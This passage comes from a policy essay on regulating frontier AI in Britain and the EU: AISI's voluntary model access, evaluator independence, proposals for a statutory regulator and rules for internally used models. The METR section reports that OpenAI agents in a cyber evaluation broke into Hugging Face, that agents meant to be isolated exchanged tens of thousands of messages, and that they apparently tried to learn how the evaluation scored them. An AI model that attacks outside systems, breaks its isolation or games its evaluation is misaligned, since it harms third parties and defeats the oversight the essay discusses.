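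But the test conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. In its July tests, AISI gave models internet access and disabled their developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that such results do not translate directly to normal customer use. A developer could reasonably answer that its safeguards would have stopped the attack, and the regulator would then need to test again with the safeguards on.

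AISI also depends on the goodwill of others for every test. In September it did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported.

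By 12 October the UK had regained access, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under a voluntary agreement, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the tests would continue. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

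AISI has access to models, but it has no right to see the emails in which managers set a launch date or the list of tests they rejected, and it cannot act on what it finds. In January an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might seriously help somebody build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In reply, Narayan mentioned public procurement rules and laws on dangerous materials, but no power to stop the release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

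AISI comes closest to a capable regulator in its staffing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put AISI's funding at £400 million to the end of the decade. Spread over six years, that is about £67 million a year, or almost two-thirds of what ONR spends on the whole nuclear industry. AISI's job advertisements have offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000. That is high for the British civil service, but American developers have advertised research posts at well over $300,000. AISI can compete for people who want public service or early access to many companies' models, though some of them would probably leave if it lost that access.

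### What METR could see

Outsiders can learn different things from a company's records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published a report on 26 August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers. The evidence was in the records of what the agents had written and done, and somebody who could only send questions to the finished model would have struggled to discover any of this.

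METR has no legal powers, so it could investigate only what OpenAI let it see. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and the public wanted an explanation. METR called its investigation "brief". An HSE inspector investigating an explosion could compel answers, but an invited investigator who suspects something is missing can only ask for it and, if the company refuses, report the refusal publicly.

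The invitation also came after the damage, whereas nothing has gone wrong yet in the two-week dispute. The managers in that dispute would gain little by opening their records to someone who might agree with their staff.

AISI and METR might not lose access to models at the same time. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments from access for independent evaluators and for security researchers. When the US government treats a model as a national security matter, an American nonprofit may still get access to it while a British government body does not. A British regulator could therefore benefit from contracting with METR or a similar group as well as having its own testers, although it would be relying on Americans for both the model and the assessment of it.

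### Who can dismiss the checker?

Hiring outsiders is the quickest way for an authority to make up for missing expertise. Under the EU code, developers should use independent external evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The evaluators should receive enough staff time, computing power and documentation. Where the risk justifies it and security allows, they should also be able to test a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed.

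The developer usually chooses these evaluators, and can choose different ones next time. The assessors who joined OpenAI in November see more than most because some of them work inside the company, but they work under agreements that OpenAI might not renew if a report embarrasses it. METR avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

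Losing a client is a particular worry for evaluators because they have so few potential clients. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each of four developers would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and the other three would notice the reason.

Under a licensing scheme, AI evaluators could also lose their right to practise. Company auditors already face this risk, because the company pays them but a public body can bar them from practising. This has not always been enough. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A licence for AI evaluators should therefore forbid them to sell other services to the companies they check.

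A better arrangement would let the regulator choose the evaluator, bill the developer and receive the report directly. The developer would have no right to dismiss anyone. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, as much as half a day of delay in the earlier example, so money need not be an obstacle. Finding 20 people who understand frontier models and do not want to work for a frontier developer would be much harder than paying them.

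The White House has chosen a weaker version. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

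An external auditor may well find faults that a company's own staff missed, and directors who receive a critical written report will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. But unless the company has promised otherwise, it can replace an auditor it dislikes, ignore the advice or leave the accord. Offshore operators also choose their own verifiers, but HSE can ask to see any reservations the verifiers had. The accord would help a regulator far more if each auditor had to send the government a copy of every warning the board rejected.

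### Should AISI become the regulator?

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science wants a new AI regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. The committee's November report listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had asked in July for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

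The government has so far preferred to regulate AI where people use it, so a medical regulator, for instance, checks an AI tool for hospitals. This is sensible for risks that depend on the setting. But Oliver Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that only the developer can correct some faults. If a model is too easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards, the government can ask a handful of developers to fix it, or ask thousands of businesses that have neither the skill nor the access. He is surely right about this. For example, no hospital or bank that bought the finished model could have run the two-week evaluation before the launch.

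The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 against making AISI the regulator, although doing so would save time because AISI already has the staff. It compared AISI to a national measurement laboratory, which companies trust because it does technical work and does not punish them. A developer that shows AISI an unfinished model and discusses its flaws frankly might stop if AISI could use those flaws to block the release. AISI would then learn less about the model, even with a legal right to access it.

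Ritchie calls this a serious concern and proposes keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. He also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. AISI currently gives developers a useful free service, but as models become more dangerous, its warnings might be used as evidence in negligence claims, which would give developers a reason not to ask for them.

The events of September support him. AISI lost access to some models when policy changed in Washington, although it was not a regulator and had threatened nobody. Britain therefore has less to lose by legislating than it appeared to in 2024. But a government that had just recovered its access might hesitate to give American companies or officials a new grievance.

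Separating the two bodies would also be expensive. If AISI could not tell the regulator what it had learned, the regulator would need its own model testers, and both would recruit from the same small group of people. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to share relevant information with other regulators, which would save money but worry the developers whom Ritchie hopes to reassure. As one compromise, AISI could keep what a developer volunteers confidential unless it finds an imminent danger, and the regulator could use its own legal powers to order, and pay for, a separate AISI test. The regulator could use the results in a dispute, and AISI's staff would not have to investigate a company using evidence the company had given them in confidence.

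A law could also make AISI answer to Parliament more promptly. In September, MPs complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date offered fell in a recess, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament. The delay was minor, but a body that helps decide whether a model is safe enough should expect questions from elected politicians.

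Ministers have promised less than the committee wants. In October Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs he wanted developers to report incidents and independent experts to assess how well developers managed risks. He hopes for an international agreement a year later, at the G20 summit in Manchester, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported.

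### Developers based abroad

ONR can send an inspector to any nuclear site in Great Britain. A British AI regulator would deal mainly with companies whose managers, engineers and computers are in the United States. It could search a London office, but the test records it wanted might be in San Francisco.

The regulator's main threat would be to keep the model out of Britain. Suppose British customers provide 4 per cent of the new model's extra profit, or $800,000 a day. If the regulator demanded two more weeks of evaluation before a British release, the delay would cost the developer about $11 million, and the developer would probably agree. But it could still release the model everywhere else on Monday, and criminals abroad could use it to attack a British hospital despite the delay.

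To prevent this, the regulator would have to persuade the developer to wait everywhere, which would cost the developer $280 million. The developer could stay out of Britain for 350 days before losing that much. If the EU provides a fifth of its profit, as assumed earlier, it could stay out of the EU for 70 days. The AI Office therefore has much more leverage than a British regulator would, and the two would have even more if they made the same demand together.

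A country can block some harms on its own. Ritchie gives the example of a model that is easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, which Britain could ban whatever the United States decided. A national regulator could also require a developer to have a local representative and deposit its safety records in Britain before selling there. These rules would cost the developer very little, and the regulator would not have to request documents from across the Atlantic when a dispute began.

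### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can cause harm with a model it never sells. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so a ban on sales would not have stopped them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that the Office has no power over a model until its release. The Office could answer that, under the code of practice, developers are already expected to evaluate models and protect them against theft before release, and that the duty to assess a model would mean little if it began only once the model was on sale.

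California has a clearer rule, which requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and models improve so quickly that a company could train one, use it in its own research and replace it before the next summary was due.

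Fixed reporting rules would need to match that speed. The most useful rule would require a developer to tell the authority before giving a new model access to the company's internal systems or the internet, and to include the test results and any objections from its staff. The committee of MPs wants British safeguards to apply during development, but a British regulator could enforce such a rule only against a company with something to lose in Britain. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could enforce it more easily than almost anyone else and already has an office that receives their reports.
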